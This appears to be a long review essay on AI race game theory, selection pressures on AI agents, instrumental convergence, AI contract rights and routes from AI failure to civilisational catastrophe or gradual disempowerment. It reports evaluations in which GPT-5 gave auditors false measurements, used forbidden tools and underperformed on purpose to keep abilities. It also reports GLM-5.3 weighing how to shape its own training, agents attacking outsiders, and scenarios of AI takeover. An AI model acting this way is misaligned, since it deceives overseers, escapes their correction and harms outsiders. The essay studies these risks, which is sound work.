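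The player who had gone further won a prize worth £2, or the players split it if they tied. But a winner could suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 per cent. For example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half the rounds under the 60 per cent maximum had a 30 per cent chance of losing everything.

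Before collecting data, Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions. They expected people to play more safely when the maximum risk was 90 per cent than when it was 60 per cent, and people's attitudes to risk, measured by a choice between gambles, to predict their behaviour. The data supported neither prediction. From the second round on, participants chose Unsafe 55.8 per cent of the time at the 60 per cent maximum and 56.4 per cent at the 90 per cent maximum.

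The researchers added the 10 per cent version later, and the figure for it was 64 per cent. The figure was therefore only about eight percentage points lower when the maximum risk was nine times as high, though the comparison is imperfect because the later group had a different mix of nationalities.

The rules may explain some of this. In a nine-round race against an opponent who always chooses Safe, a player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize instead of half. Even when the maximum risk is 90 per cent, that one choice carries only a 10 per cent risk of a setback. The temptation to edge ahead was therefore strong in every version.

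Fernández Domingos and Han then looked for other patterns. The clearest was that people responded to their rivals. The odds of an Unsafe choice were about 2.3 times as high if the rival had just made one. People who started with an Unsafe choice also tended to make more of them later.

The evidence for the claim in the paper's title is weaker. When both players had just chosen Safe, the one who was behind was more likely to choose Unsafe, but this result was barely significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When a participant had just chosen Unsafe and the rival had not, the estimated effect of being behind was in the opposite direction. The researchers found these patterns after their predictions had failed, so the patterns still need testing on new data.

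Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, gave the same game to seven language models. In the first five rounds, the share of Unsafe choices was 17 per cent for GPT-5-nano, 22 per cent for Claude Sonnet 5 and 33 per cent for Claude Opus 5. GPT-5.4-nano, at 54 per cent, was close to the human figure of 56 per cent, and the three Gemini models ranged from 73 to 83 per cent. Opus 5 responded to the risk far more sharply than people did. It chose Unsafe almost every time at the lowest maximum risk and almost never at the highest.

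Despite similar averages, the human players used a wide range of strategies, while most of the models kept to a few. When Pham and colleagues described a company's executive to the models as a risk-taker instead of a cautious person, the share of Unsafe choices rose by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. The human players' own attitudes to risk had almost no connection with how they played.

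A model can also play plausibly without understanding the game. When the researchers tested one small model, Qwen2.5-7B, it recalled the rules correctly 97 per cent of the time but worked out how a move would change the state of the race only 22 per cent of the time. The researchers did not report the same test for the seven models they compared with people, so those models' choices may not reflect an understanding of the risks.

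Researchers can use such games to test whether players copy each other's risky moves while the rest of the situation is controlled. The games are weak evidence of what company directors would do when lives were at stake. In this game, a setback hurt only the winner, so the results do not show whether fear of a shared disaster makes people hold back. Nobody played without a rival, so they also do not show how much of the risk-taking came from competition.

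### When a country gains by holding back

Governments often justify racing on the grounds that a rival country would otherwise win. Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, disputes this, arguing that going fast is not clearly good even for selfish reasons. The RAND Corporation has published a simple test of when it is. In Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, two countries each choose between a baseline pace and an accelerated one. AGI is worth *A* to the country that develops it first and *B* to the other. A country that keeps to the baseline while its rival accelerates has a chance *x* of being first, and any acceleration costs both countries *c* in expected harm. The countries are in a prisoner's dilemma if

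(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*

and in a stag hunt if *c* is larger than the left-hand side. The left-hand side is what a country gains by accelerating while its rival does not. If being first is worth 100, being second is worth 20 and *x* is 20 per cent, the gain is 0.3 × 80 = 24. The countries can then sustain a slower pace only if they both put the expected harm above 24.

In this model, one reckless country is enough to cause all the shared harm, so a country whose rival accelerates always does better by accelerating too. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that this could change if two reckless countries were more dangerous than one, as they are in the two-lab example.

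Repeated choices can make restraint easier. Suppose each country keeps to the baseline until the other accelerates, and then both accelerate for good. If progress short of AGI pays the same at either pace, Abraham and colleagues' condition for restraint simplifies to

*c* > *a*(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*)

where *a* is the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. In the example, the harm needs to exceed only 2.4 if that chance is 10 per cent, but 12 if it is 50 per cent. A country that cheats gets one round's head start before its rival responds, and the head start is worth more when AGI is close. Quick detection makes the rounds shorter and so reduces the temptation. For this reason the RAND researchers put a lot of weight on ways for countries to verify each other's pace.

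*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* makes a similar argument about superintelligence. Let winning the race be worth *W*, let a catastrophe be a loss of size *D*, and let *q* be the chance that the winner loses control of its AI. If nobody builds the system, nothing changes. A country whose rival has paused should then pause as well if

*q* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

A 10 per cent risk of catastrophe is enough to make a developer hold back if the catastrophe would be nine times as bad as winning would be good. If it would be 99 times as bad, a 1 per cent risk is enough.

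The post was partly a reply to Hunter Ash, who has little sympathy for AI safety advocates. It quotes his argument that nuclear deterrence works because a country can build weapons without using them, whereas building AGI and "firing" it are the same action. Ash says a country that paused while its rival secretly built an aligned AGI could not retaliate. He concludes that deterrence fails unless the chance of doom is "well north of 50%".

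The formula leaves out the cost of losing because a country cannot lose to a rival that has really paused. But that cost affects how much a country needs to trust its rival before pausing. Suppose *q* is 20 per cent and a catastrophe is nine times as bad as winning is good. If losing is only as bad as winning is good, a country should pause when it thinks its rival is at least 44 per cent likely to pause. If losing is five times as bad, the threshold rises to 71 per cent. Ash's worry is therefore a good argument for strict verification, but it does not show that an agreement is impossible.

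The values of *W* and *D* also depend on who is deciding. A reader of the post pointed out that winning could be as good as a catastrophe is bad, in which case the threshold would be 50 per cent. The reader also noted that superintelligence might save a leader from ageing and death. A leader who hoped for that could accept risks that most citizens would reject.

### If the rival races anyway

In *Against racing to AGI*, Leonard Dung and Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum start with the payoffs that supporters of racing might give. If two countries both hold back, each gets 3. If both race, each gets 2. If only one races, it gets 4 and its rival gets 0. Only the order of these numbers matters. The paper then lowers two of them, from 2 to 1 for each country when both race and from 4 to 3 for a country that races alone.

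The payoff is lower when both race because some dangers would remain even if AGI were technically aligned. Whoever controlled an aligned AGI could misuse it. A country that expected to lose the race might start a war to avoid losing. People might gradually hand over control to AI systems, even if each system did what it was told. Racing could also upset nuclear deterrence. If AI could locate a country's missile submarines, its leaders might fear losing their ability to retaliate and keep their nuclear forces ready to launch at very short notice. Treaties and laws could reduce some of these dangers, but governments cannot speed up negotiation and public debate as much as companies can speed up research.

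Racing alone also brings less benefit than its supporters expect. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum share Bauschard's doubts about the value of a small lead, and they think a large one would be hard to keep. When their paper came out in July 2025, AI companies' security was at about level two or three on a five-level scale, and only the top level would withstand a determined attack by a well-resourced state. A rival could steal the leader's model or sabotage its data centres. A rapid intelligence explosion might produce a much bigger lead, but it would also raise the chance that no country controlled the result.

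Even with the revised payoffs, racing is never worse for a country than holding back, and it is sometimes better. If the rival holds back, the country gets 3 either way. If the rival races, the country gets 1 by racing and 0 by holding back. The case against racing therefore depends on the paper's further claim that one country's choice affects the other's. If the United States races, China has more reason to think that it must race too.

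In 2025 Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum thought that no real race to AGI was under way. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers still moved between countries, and many leading models were open for anyone to download. They warned that racing could be a self-fulfilling prophecy. They do not say what a country should do if it is certain that its rival will race whatever happens. They consider that case unrealistic, while Aschenbrenner and Ash think it is close to the truth.

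*Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026), another RAND study, reaches a more pessimistic conclusion about the United States and China. In its simplest model, the two countries end up sabotaging each other, although cooperation would give them the most economic growth. The prospect of decisive new weapons or pre-emptive strikes makes the rivalry worse, and so does repeating the game. By contrast, repetition makes restraint easier in Abraham and colleagues' model, so its effect depends on what the countries can do to each other between rounds. Root finds that growing shared existential risks could still create conditions for cooperation.

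Some strategists propose keeping the peace through "mutually assured AI malfunction", in which each country threatens to disable any rival project heading for superintelligence, by hacking it or, as a last resort, bombing it. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think this could buy time but wouldn't work permanently, because better chips and algorithms would eventually let developers do without huge data centres. The threat would also become more dangerous as projects improved their defences against hacking. If missiles were the only way left to stop a project, a mistaken report about what was happening inside a data centre could start a war.

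## Whether AI agents would restrain themselves

Suppose AI agents run most of a country's factories, and electricity runs short one winter. The agents could outbid every household for power, or they could leave enough to heat people's homes. Their developers might want them to leave enough, but the agents' behaviour would depend on the goals they had actually acquired. One argument that they would outbid the households comes from evolution, and another from what it takes to pursue almost any goal.

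### Why ruthless agents might spread

Hendrycks (2023), in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, argues that the most influential agents will probably be selfish, even if many developers build considerate ones. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, starts from three conditions that the biologist Richard Lewontin set out for natural selection. None of them mentions genes or living things:

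- Individuals differ. Companies and armies will give their agents different goals, abilities and limits.
- Later individuals resemble earlier ones. Developers copy and adjust old models, reuse training methods and imitate rivals' successes.
- Some kinds spread faster than others. Customers buy more copies of agents that are cheaper or get better results.

Hendrycks uses "selfish" to mean behaviour that helps an agent's own kind to spread at the expense of others, whatever the agent intends. Yang and Zhai expected survival-driven machines to stay rare because few people would pay for one, but Hendrycks argues that they could spread without anyone wanting one. If a company can easily switch off one agent but relies on another for its daily work, it will switch off the first more readily, and the second kind will become more common.

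Hendrycks (2023), in *The Darwinian Argument for Worrying About AI*, gives a business example. A chief executive has an AI assistant that drafts emails and suggests purchases. It does both better than the staff, so the executive lets it manage the inbox and then spend money from the company's bank account. After months without an error, the executive stops checking its work and gives it open-ended tasks, such as planning a marketing campaign or finding security flaws in a competitor's computers. Companies that supervise their agents more closely fall behind, and eventually the executive is in charge only in name.

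In Hendrycks's scenario, some companies also give their agents weaker rules. One replaces "don't break the law" with "don't get caught breaking the law". Its agent can do everything a law-abiding agent can, and can also commit a crime when that would be profitable and nobody would notice. Hendrycks expects governments and armed forces to face the same pressure and to adopt whichever agents best help them beat their rivals.

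A small advantage can be enough. Suppose one agent in ten has the weaker rule, and whenever companies renew their agents, they make 5 per cent more copies of that kind. After *n* renewals,

lax agents ÷ strict agents = (1/9) × 1.05ⁿ

The lax agents make up nine tenths of the total after about 90 renewals. That would take about 90 years if companies renewed their agents annually, but less than two years if they did so weekly. This is why Hendrycks emphasises how quickly one generation of AI can replace another.

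### Breeding or wild evolution?

In *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (Marginal Revolution, 2023), the economist Tyler Cowen complained that Hendrycks had drawn extreme conclusions without a formal model, and he wanted one that included people's choices. People copy and recommend the AIs that please them, and most don't want a ruthless assistant any more than a ruthless employee. They could also use contracts that reward an agent for good results, as they do with human workers.

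The calculation above can be crudely adjusted to include people's choices. If regulators or customers find and withdraw a fraction *d* of the lax agents at each renewal, the ratio is multiplied by 1.05 × (1 − *d*) instead of 1.05, so the lax agents become rarer if *d* is above 4.8 per cent. If breaking the law were so profitable that companies made 50 per cent more copies of the lax kind, people would have to withdraw more than a third of them each time. Whether selection favours restraint or ruthlessness depends on how profitable misconduct is and how often people catch it, and Hendrycks does not show that the profits must outweigh the effect of getting caught.

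*The Selfish Machine?*, by Boudry and Friederich, compares AI development to animal breeding. Dogs meet Lewontin's conditions for evolution by selection as fully as wolves do, yet many breeds are meek and obedient because owners kill aggressive dogs or stop them from reproducing. Biologists usually call an animal domesticated if people control its reproduction. AI systems meet that definition because developers decide which models to train, release and retire. Engineers also redesign AI systems in large, deliberate steps and borrow ideas from rivals, whereas evolution in the wild mostly proceeds by small, undirected changes passed from parent to offspring.

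Hendrycks had anticipated this reply. He argues that competition dictates much of what people select, so a developer who picks the most competitive agent has the same effect as natural selection. Selection by people can also favour the wrong traits. If users prefer an assistant that appears useful, they may end up with one that flatters them or hides bad news. According to Forethought's *Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, the behaviour that developers choose for present models will strongly influence later and more powerful ones. Both the benefits of careful breeding now and the effects of mistakes could therefore last.

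An agent can also be obedient without being restrained. Boudry and Friederich point out that people have bred some dogs to attack, and that an army might select its AI systems for lethality, so "domesticated" does not mean "safe". The agent that breaks the law without getting caught may be loyal to the company that owns it. Buyers have good reason to reject an agent that cheats them, but much less reason to reject one that cheats somebody else on their behalf. The comparison with breeding therefore gives good reason to doubt that agents will turn on their owners, but little reason to doubt that they will be ruthless towards everyone else.

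Boudry and Friederich accept that the danger would return if AI systems went "feral", copying themselves without supervision and competing for money and computing power. They add that even then, intelligent agents might plan their own development instead of leaving it to blind selection. Whether that would be better for people would depend on the agents' goals.

### Why almost any goal might lead to a search for power

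The second argument applies even to a single agent with no competitors. An AI whose only goal is to prove mathematical theorems could use money to hire research assistants or rent more computers, and it would prove nothing if somebody switched it off. Certain subgoals, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources, are useful for a wide variety of final goals. Philosophers call this idea instrumental convergence, and Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini review it in *Artificial Intelligence*. An agent could therefore compete with people for resources without hating them or valuing power for its own sake.

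To get from this idea to a prediction that agents will seek power, several things must be true:

| Premise | How it could fail |
|---|---|
| The agent has goals and plans how to achieve them | Developers might build capable systems without goals of their own, as the researcher Eric Drexler has proposed |
| More resources and continued operation would help with its particular goals | Its goals might be limited, or unlike most possible goals |
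| It could get them at an acceptable risk | People might catch it and shut it down |
| Nothing else it cares about outweighs the benefit | It might also value honesty, obedience or human welfare |

The third premise becomes easier to satisfy as agents gain influence. Suppose the theorem-proving agent has a 40 per cent chance of finding a proof with the computers it has, and a 70 per cent chance if it secretly takes over more. If people catch it, they will shut it down before it finds the proof. An agent that cares only about the proof would take the extra computers only if the chance of getting caught were below 43 per cent. Its good behaviour while people can watch it closely is therefore weak evidence of what it would do later.

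Philosophers disagree about which subgoals are useful for most goals. Bales and his co-authors report that Dmitri Gallow found a good case for some and not for others. Peter Salib doubts that agents would generally want to improve themselves, because an agent might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. Ben Goertzel objects more broadly that what matters is which goals future systems will actually have. Developers' intentions and training methods will shape those goals, so they won't be a random sample of all possible ones. Bales and his co-authors think people on both sides should pay more attention to this. Gallow's negative results, for instance, depend on the assumption that an AI's desires are random.

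A highly intelligent agent might restrain itself because it saw that taking what people need is wrong. Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon argue that an AI with truly general intelligence would examine its own goals and seek ethical coherence. Bales and his co-authors reply that intelligent people have threatened large parts of humanity without revising their goals. Hendrycks adds that reasoning would make AIs safe only if it could reveal moral truths, those truths were good for humans, and the AIs acted on them. An AI might conclude, for example, that it should maximise total pleasure and that replacing people with digital minds was the most efficient way to do it.

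The two arguments for ruthless agents partly conflict. In Hendrycks's evolutionary account, an agent that pursued one goal to the extreme would probably do badly against competitors that did not waste effort on a senseless obsession. Agents that hoard power can also lose out to agents that share it with allies. If Hendrycks is right, a world of many competing agents is less likely to produce the single-minded optimiser of some older AI scenarios, though people could still gradually lose control to the agents as a group.

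### Giving agents limited goals

Developers can limit an agent's goal by time, cost or scope, which removes much of its reason to seek power. For example, a shopping agent that has to find one winter coat by Friday has no obvious use for a second data centre. A spending cap works best if it is part of the agent's goal, because breaking the cap would then count as failure. If the agent treats the cap as an obstacle, it has a reason to look for a way round it.

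Even on a small task, an agent can take excessive measures if it tries to be as certain as possible of success. An agent trying to maximise the chance that a coat arrives by Friday might order from ten shops. Telling it that a 95 per cent chance is good enough would help, if training actually gave it that goal. Bales and his co-authors describe an experiment in which an AI learned to collect virtual apples and avoid monsters. It picked up shields for protection, but kept collecting them in places without monsters, where they were useless. An agent can likewise learn to gather resources in training and keep doing so after the original reason has gone.

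Competition also discourages companies from giving agents limited goals. A company may earn more by telling its agent to "find new ways to make money", one of Hendrycks's examples, than by setting it a hundred separate tasks. Limited goals are technically possible for a great deal of work, but companies have to want to use them, and the more an agent can do with an open-ended goal, the more a company loses by limiting it.

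### Whether agents would rather trade

Agents might trade with people without caring about them or fearing them, as people do with strangers. Trade can benefit both sides even if one is better at everything, because of what economists call comparative advantage. Suppose that in an hour an agent can produce 20 designs or carry out 40 inspections, while a person can produce one design or carry out four inspections. To do four inspections itself, the agent would have to give up two designs. If it instead gives the person 1.6 designs for doing them, it ends up with 0.4 more designs, and the person gets 1.6 designs instead of one.

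The example shows that trading is better than doing without trade. It does not show that the person earns enough to live on, or that the agent couldn't do better by taking what the person owns. Suppose that a group of agents earns 100 a year from its own work and 10 from trade with people. By seizing everything people own, the agents could add 50 a year to their own 100, but they would lose everything if the attempt failed. If *q* is their chance of winning, trade is the better choice when

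110 > 150*q*

so they keep the peace unless they are at least 73 per cent sure of winning. Without any trade the figure would be 67 per cent. In this example, fear of losing does much more than trade to keep the agents peaceful. If they were certain to win, trade would have to be worth more than 50 a year to stop them.

This also treats the agents as a single group, which they might not be. Agents with different owners and goals could threaten each other as much as people threaten them. Hendrycks suggests that many AIs, with human help, might work together to stop any one of them from seizing control. He warns that this fails if one agent is stronger than all the rest combined, and that it would be catastrophic if the AIs cooperated against people instead.

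### Contract rights for AI

Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems with human-level abilities will by default have goals that people don't share, and that the resulting strategic competition could lead to catastrophic violence. In a summary for the Institute for Law & AI, they propose making trade with such systems more attractive by giving them legal rights to make contracts, hold property and sue over certain basic harms. They think the right to make contracts matters most, and note that corporations and states already have rights like these.

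According to *Beyond Control*, which supports the proposal, Salib and Goldstein model the present situation as a prisoner's dilemma between humans and AIs. An invented example shows how contracts could change this. Each side gets 1 if both keep the peace, 2 if it attacks a peaceful opponent, −4 if it keeps the peace and is attacked, and −2 if both attack. Each side then does better by attacking, whatever the other does. If contracts add 2 to the value of mutual peace, each side gets 3 when both keep the peace but still only 2 for attacking a peaceful opponent. The game becomes a stag hunt, and with these payoffs each side does better by keeping the peace if it thinks the other is more than two-thirds likely to do the same.

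Contracts remove the incentive to attack only while the agents gain enough from them, which in this example means more than 1. If AI systems learned to do for themselves everything they had paid people to do, their gain would shrink and attacking would again be their better choice, even if people still gained a great deal from trade. Hendrycks argues that reciprocity breaks down in this way. Humans rarely cooperate with ravens because ravens have little to offer them, and very capable AIs might see people similarly while continuing to trade with each other.

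Hendrycks also opposes giving AIs rights for the next several decades, because rights would make it harder for people to influence which agents survive and spread. Property would increase an agent's influence, since it could rent computers and hire staff without asking anyone. A contract can secure an agent's cooperation only if the agent has interests separate from its owner's. If an AI purchasing agent does whatever its company wants, a contract with the agent is in effect a contract with the company. Salib and Goldstein's case is strongest for a period in which AI systems have goals of their own and could do great harm, but still need people. Nobody knows how long that period would last, or whether people could use it to build protections that would hold afterwards.

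Scientific American's *Our Evolutionary Past Can Teach Us about AI's Future* describes a possible future with two AI-run states, where humans no longer contribute much to the economy. One state devotes itself to giving its people every pleasure, while the other spends less on people and more on resources and technology. The second grows more powerful, might take over the first, and might eventually get rid of its own humans.

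How fast this would happen depends on the share of income that looking after people takes up. Suppose the two states start equal, and each reinvests whatever it doesn't spend on people and earns 10 per cent a year on it. If one spends 20 per cent of its income on people and the other spends 5 per cent, the second will be about twice as large after 50 years. But if both became so rich that looking after people took only 0.1 per cent of their income, a state that abandoned its people would be only about half a per cent larger after 50 years than one that didn't. Competition would then put little pressure on agents to neglect people, as long as people's demands did not grow with the economy. The agents would still need some reason to look after people, such as a goal that developers had successfully given them.

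### What researchers know about agents' motives

Many models write out their reasoning before they act, which gives researchers some evidence about their motives. *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (Højmark and Newman, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 occasionally considered how its actions might affect later training. Højmark and Newman noticed this while reviewing ordinary behavioural tests for Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI, although nothing in the tests mentioned training or future models. In some cases, GLM-5.3 reasoned that misbehaving now could make similar behaviour more likely in future, and it considered what kind of agent it wanted to be.

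In these cases GLM-5.3 seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Højmark and Newman worry that a model with bad goals could use the same reasoning to behave well in training, keep its goals and act on them after release. Their best guess is that the habit came from reinforcement learning, which taught the model to think elaborately about what would earn a reward. OpenAI has reported similar reasoning in an internal model, which sometimes avoided behaviour that training might reinforce, sometimes went ahead anyway, and sometimes asked for its outputs to be excluded from training.

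These findings weaken one of Boudry and Friederich's replies, which is that the fear of deception is circular because an AI would hide its selfishness from the people selecting it only if it were already selfish. GLM-5.3 appeared to protect goals that were not selfish. To resist selection, an agent may need only a goal and an understanding of how training could change that goal. If training had given it a slightly wrong goal, it might protect that goal too, making the mistake harder for developers to correct. There is no sign that GLM-5.3 has done this, and the examples do not show how common its reasoning is because researchers picked them out of transcripts.

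Other tests have found models breaking rules to reach a goal. In 2025, Apollo Research's *Apollo’s GPT-5 evaluations (for OpenAI’s system card)* described GPT-5 giving auditors false measurements to avoid regulatory violations and using tools it had promised not to use. GPT-5 also deliberately underperformed on some tests so that nobody would remove abilities it needed for a long-term goal, as instrumental convergence predicts. The goal testers put in its instructions strongly affected how much it deceived. It deceived less often than OpenAI's earlier model o3, so more capable models are not necessarily more deceptive. Still, a company that tells its agent to care only about profit may undo some of the restraint that the developer trained into it.

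Good behaviour in tests is also hard to interpret, because models often suspect they are being tested. OpenAI found that by the end of some reinforcement learning, its models reasoned so elaborately about what a test might reward that researchers struggled to tell whether a model thought it was in training. Models can also misjudge what a test rewards. One might recognise a test of whether it will refuse dangerous instructions, but wrongly conclude that obeying them will earn a reward.

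Failures of restraint have already affected outsiders. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. Such failures can happen without a desire for power. *Training agents on the aftermath of their actions* distinguishes knowing what an action would cause from letting that knowledge affect the choice. An agent may be able to explain why shutting down a server would harm its users, yet give that harm little weight after hours of trying to get past an obstacle. Teaching it more about the consequences would not help much, because it already knows them.

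## How greater influence could end civilisation, and what could stop it

People haven't destroyed civilisation, so human-level influence alone would not make AI agents a threat to it. Agents would also have to escape some of the limits that have kept human mistakes and crimes from doing permanent damage. They could do so because they differ from people in their speed, their numbers, how similar they are to one another and what they need to survive.

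The speed of a harmful process matters because institutions take time to react. Suppose the authorities need three days to stop one. A process that doubles in size every week would grow by about a third in that time, while one that doubles every six hours would grow to 4,096 times its original size.

Human tyrants depend on other people. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025), in *Gradual Disempowerment*, point out that even totalitarian states need people to staff their security services. Those people can refuse orders or join a coup. An AI agent that could run thousands of copies of itself would need far fewer human helpers.

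Copies of a model also share its flaws. Suppose 1,000 companies each have a 1 per cent chance of a serious failure this year. If the failures are independent, about ten will fail, and the chance that 30 or more do is less than one in a million. If all the companies use the same model and only a flaw in that model can cause the failure, there is a 99 per cent chance that none fails and a 1 per cent chance that they all do. The average number of failures is ten either way, but only the shared flaw could stop a whole economy at once.

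Finally, a data centre needs electricity, cooling and spare parts, but not a living biosphere. A human ruler who ruined the world's farmland would starve along with everyone else. This difference matters only if machines can keep industry going by themselves, because for now people make the spare parts, and they need food.

### From a hazard to a permanent loss

Sienicki and Sienicki divide the path from an AI failure to the end of civilisation into steps, and argue that each needs its own evidence. Proving that agents can cause serious accidents, for example, does little to establish whether survivors could rebuild.

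| Link | What would have to happen | What could break it |
|---|---|---|
| Hazardous event | An agent pursues a bad goal, somebody misuses one, or a company deploys one carelessly | Better training, testing and tight permissions |
| Spread | Other services depend on the one that failed, or share its flaw | Different suppliers, separate networks and manual controls |
| Failed intervention | People notice too late, can't reach every part of the problem or can't afford to switch it off | Monitoring, clear authority to act and working alternatives |
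| Catastrophe | The harm reaches the scale of civilisation | Emergency services, stockpiles and help from unaffected regions |
| Failed recovery | Survivors lack the people, knowledge or organisation to rebuild | Retained skills, independent communications and institutions that still work |
| Permanent outcome | No realistic way back remains | Any surviving group that can recover or regain control |

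A terrible accident can still be several steps short of ending civilisation. Suppose most of a country's supermarkets order food through agents built on one model, and a faulty update makes the agents cancel deliveries. Farmers throw away milk, and hauliers lay off drivers. Managers could telephone their suppliers if they still had staff who knew how to order by hand. If not, the army could distribute food. Even a famine that killed millions would leave survivors who could farm, and other countries that could help them.

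In this example, switching off the agents would prevent more cancellations, but it would not refill the shelves. It could even make the shortage worse if the supermarkets had no other way to order. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish between stopping a system and stopping the process it has started, which may continue through other machines or through people who have already acted on its output.

The last step in the argument is the hardest to establish, because anyone who predicts a permanent loss has to explain what would block every route to recovery.

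Gradual disempowerment does not follow this chain, because it can happen without any disaster.

### The gap between capability and control

Several links depend on whether people's means of control keep up with what agents can do. Sienicki and Sienicki express this as a gap,

*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

where the first term stands for what AI systems can do that has serious consequences at time *t*, and the second for people's capacity to test, monitor, limit and interrupt them.

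In a few cases both terms could have the same unit. Suppose a hospital's agent writes 100 prescriptions a day and its pharmacists can check 150, so the gap is −50. A year later the agent writes 140 and the pharmacists can check 160. The gap has risen to −20, but the pharmacists can still check every prescription. If the agent then writes 300 a day and the pharmacists can check 200, at least 100 a day go unchecked.

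Even then, the gap does not give the probability that a patient will be harmed, which depends on how often the agent makes mistakes, how dangerous those mistakes are and whether a nurse would notice them. The gap is a much poorer guide to the probability of a catastrophe, because that also depends on spread and recovery, and the gap covers only prevention.

Usually there is no common unit, so nobody knows how many audits would offset a given improvement in an agent's ability to find security flaws. A single score could also hide a fatal weakness, since excellent monitoring is of little use if nobody has the authority to act on a warning. Sienicki and Sienicki therefore use the gap to organise questions and do not estimate the risk. Evidence that AI is improving faster, such as METR's assessment of Anthropic, covers only one side of the gap.

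### A sudden attack

In the sudden version of the catastrophe, agents seize control or kill people on an enormous scale. The RAND Corporation's *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (May 2025) examines the most extreme form, human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the work, describes it in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. His team consisted of a scientist, an engineer and a mathematician, all sceptical about the danger.

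They began with the hypothesis that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat, and then tried to prove themselves wrong. They did not ask whether an AI would want to kill everyone, only whether it could. A disaster that left some people alive did not count. They looked at three threats:

- **Nuclear war:** the team found no plausible way for AI to cause extinction. Even if it launched every warhead in the world, some people would probably survive.
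- **Engineered disease:** according to The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025), the researchers could not determine whether this was a likely extinction risk, but could not rule it out. An AI would still have to reach communities that had isolated themselves.
- **Deliberate heating of the planet:** the team judged this a true extinction threat and a possible counterexample to its hypothesis, although it was unclear how AI would be instrumental in causing it. Ordinary climate change, even if AI accelerated it, would not kill everyone.

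Vermeer's team concluded that an AI would need four things to cause human extinction: that objective, control over the physical systems involved, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding its purpose, and the ability to keep running after its human maintainers had died. None of the scenarios could happen by accident, but the team thought somebody could plausibly build an AI with all four, perhaps unintentionally.

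The study gives good reasons to doubt that extinction would be easy. A disease that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer says a few thousand could eventually revive the species. However, the study's three scenarios cannot cover everything a very capable agent might try. The study acknowledges that an attacker might combine several methods, and that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster.

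The Existential Risk Observatory, a group that campaigns on these dangers, makes a different objection in *Yes RAND, AI could really cause human extinction*, which is that conquerors rarely kill everyone. The Netherlands, a country of nine million, surrendered in May 1940 after German bombers killed about 1,150 people in Rotterdam, or about 0.01 per cent of the population. If agents could take control in a similar way, they could decide later what to do with the survivors, and humanity's spread across the planet would be much less of an obstacle.

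This is the best reply to the argument from dispersal, but the Dutch example leaves out much of what conquest requires. The bombing came on the fifth day of an invasion by an army that could occupy the country. The occupiers then relied on soldiers, police and local officials, and Allied forces drove them out five years later. Agents would need robots or human collaborators to do the work of the army and the officials. Their control would be permanent only if no outside power could end it. A takeover might require far fewer deaths than extinction but would take much more organisation than a single attack.

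### Whether agents could manage without people

An AI that killed most of humanity would lose the people who run power stations, mend cables and make chips. The RAND report says that the infrastructure AI depends on "would almost certainly shut down". Even if the electricity stayed on, a data centre that lost 10 per cent of its remaining machines each year, with nobody to replace them, would have about a third left after ten years.

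This dependence gives agents a strong reason not to attack early, but it may not last. In another publication, RAND warns that millions of robots could be "a software update away from embodying AI-enabled adversaries". It also expects the benefits of robots to outweigh the risks in most settings, and thinks that existing safety practices could reduce the danger if people applied them properly. To replace human industry, robots would have to mine metals, repair power lines and build more robots, which is much harder than the household chores companies sell them to do.

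An agent could also keep people alive and working by paying, deceiving or threatening them, as human rulers have done. The need for human labour therefore protects people from extinction better than from disempowerment. It offers little protection from either if companies automate mines and factories for profit, because the companies would then be ending the agents' dependence on people.

### AI systems on the human side

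Hendrycks suggests that other AIs could help to stop a rogue agent, which is a serious reason to doubt scenarios in which one agent defeats everybody else. Defenders could use AI to find security flaws before attackers did, watch for strange behaviour and repair damage. They would also have public money, help from the police and legal access to computers.

Defenders give more protection when they differ from the attacker and from each other. Suppose three monitoring systems each miss a dangerous action 10 per cent of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it once in a thousand times. But if they are built on the same model, and half of each system's misses come from a shared blind spot, all three miss it about 5 per cent of the time. That is about 50 times as often, even though each system's own miss rate is still 10 per cent.

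Defensive agents can also be slower if they have to ask permission before acting. People could let them act immediately, but would then have to trust them with more power. Defensive agents are also less useful against the gradual route, in which there may be no attacker. Even if each agent faithfully carried out its owner's wishes, the owners' combined decisions could leave most people with less influence.

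### Losing control a little at a time

Kulveit and colleagues describe how this could happen without a sudden jump in AI's abilities or any coordinated attempt by agents to gain power. They make six claims:

1. Economies, governments and cultures mostly give people what they want, but nothing guarantees that they will continue to do so.
2. People influence these systems through deliberate choices, such as voting and shopping, and also because the systems cannot run without human work and thought.
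3. If AI does the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where a system already rewards harmful behaviour, AI may pursue the reward more effectively than people do.
5. Problems in one system aggravate problems in the others.
6. If all these systems drift away from human interests together, people could lose any real command over resources or events, and perhaps even the means to survive.

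The second claim is the most original. Even workers who have never been on strike have some power, because employers and governments need them. Kulveit and colleagues cite figures that put labour's share of American national income at about 60 per cent and consumer spending at about 70 per cent of the economy. People can buy what they want largely because they earn money by producing what others want. If AI did nearly all the work, wages would no longer connect what people produce and what they can buy.

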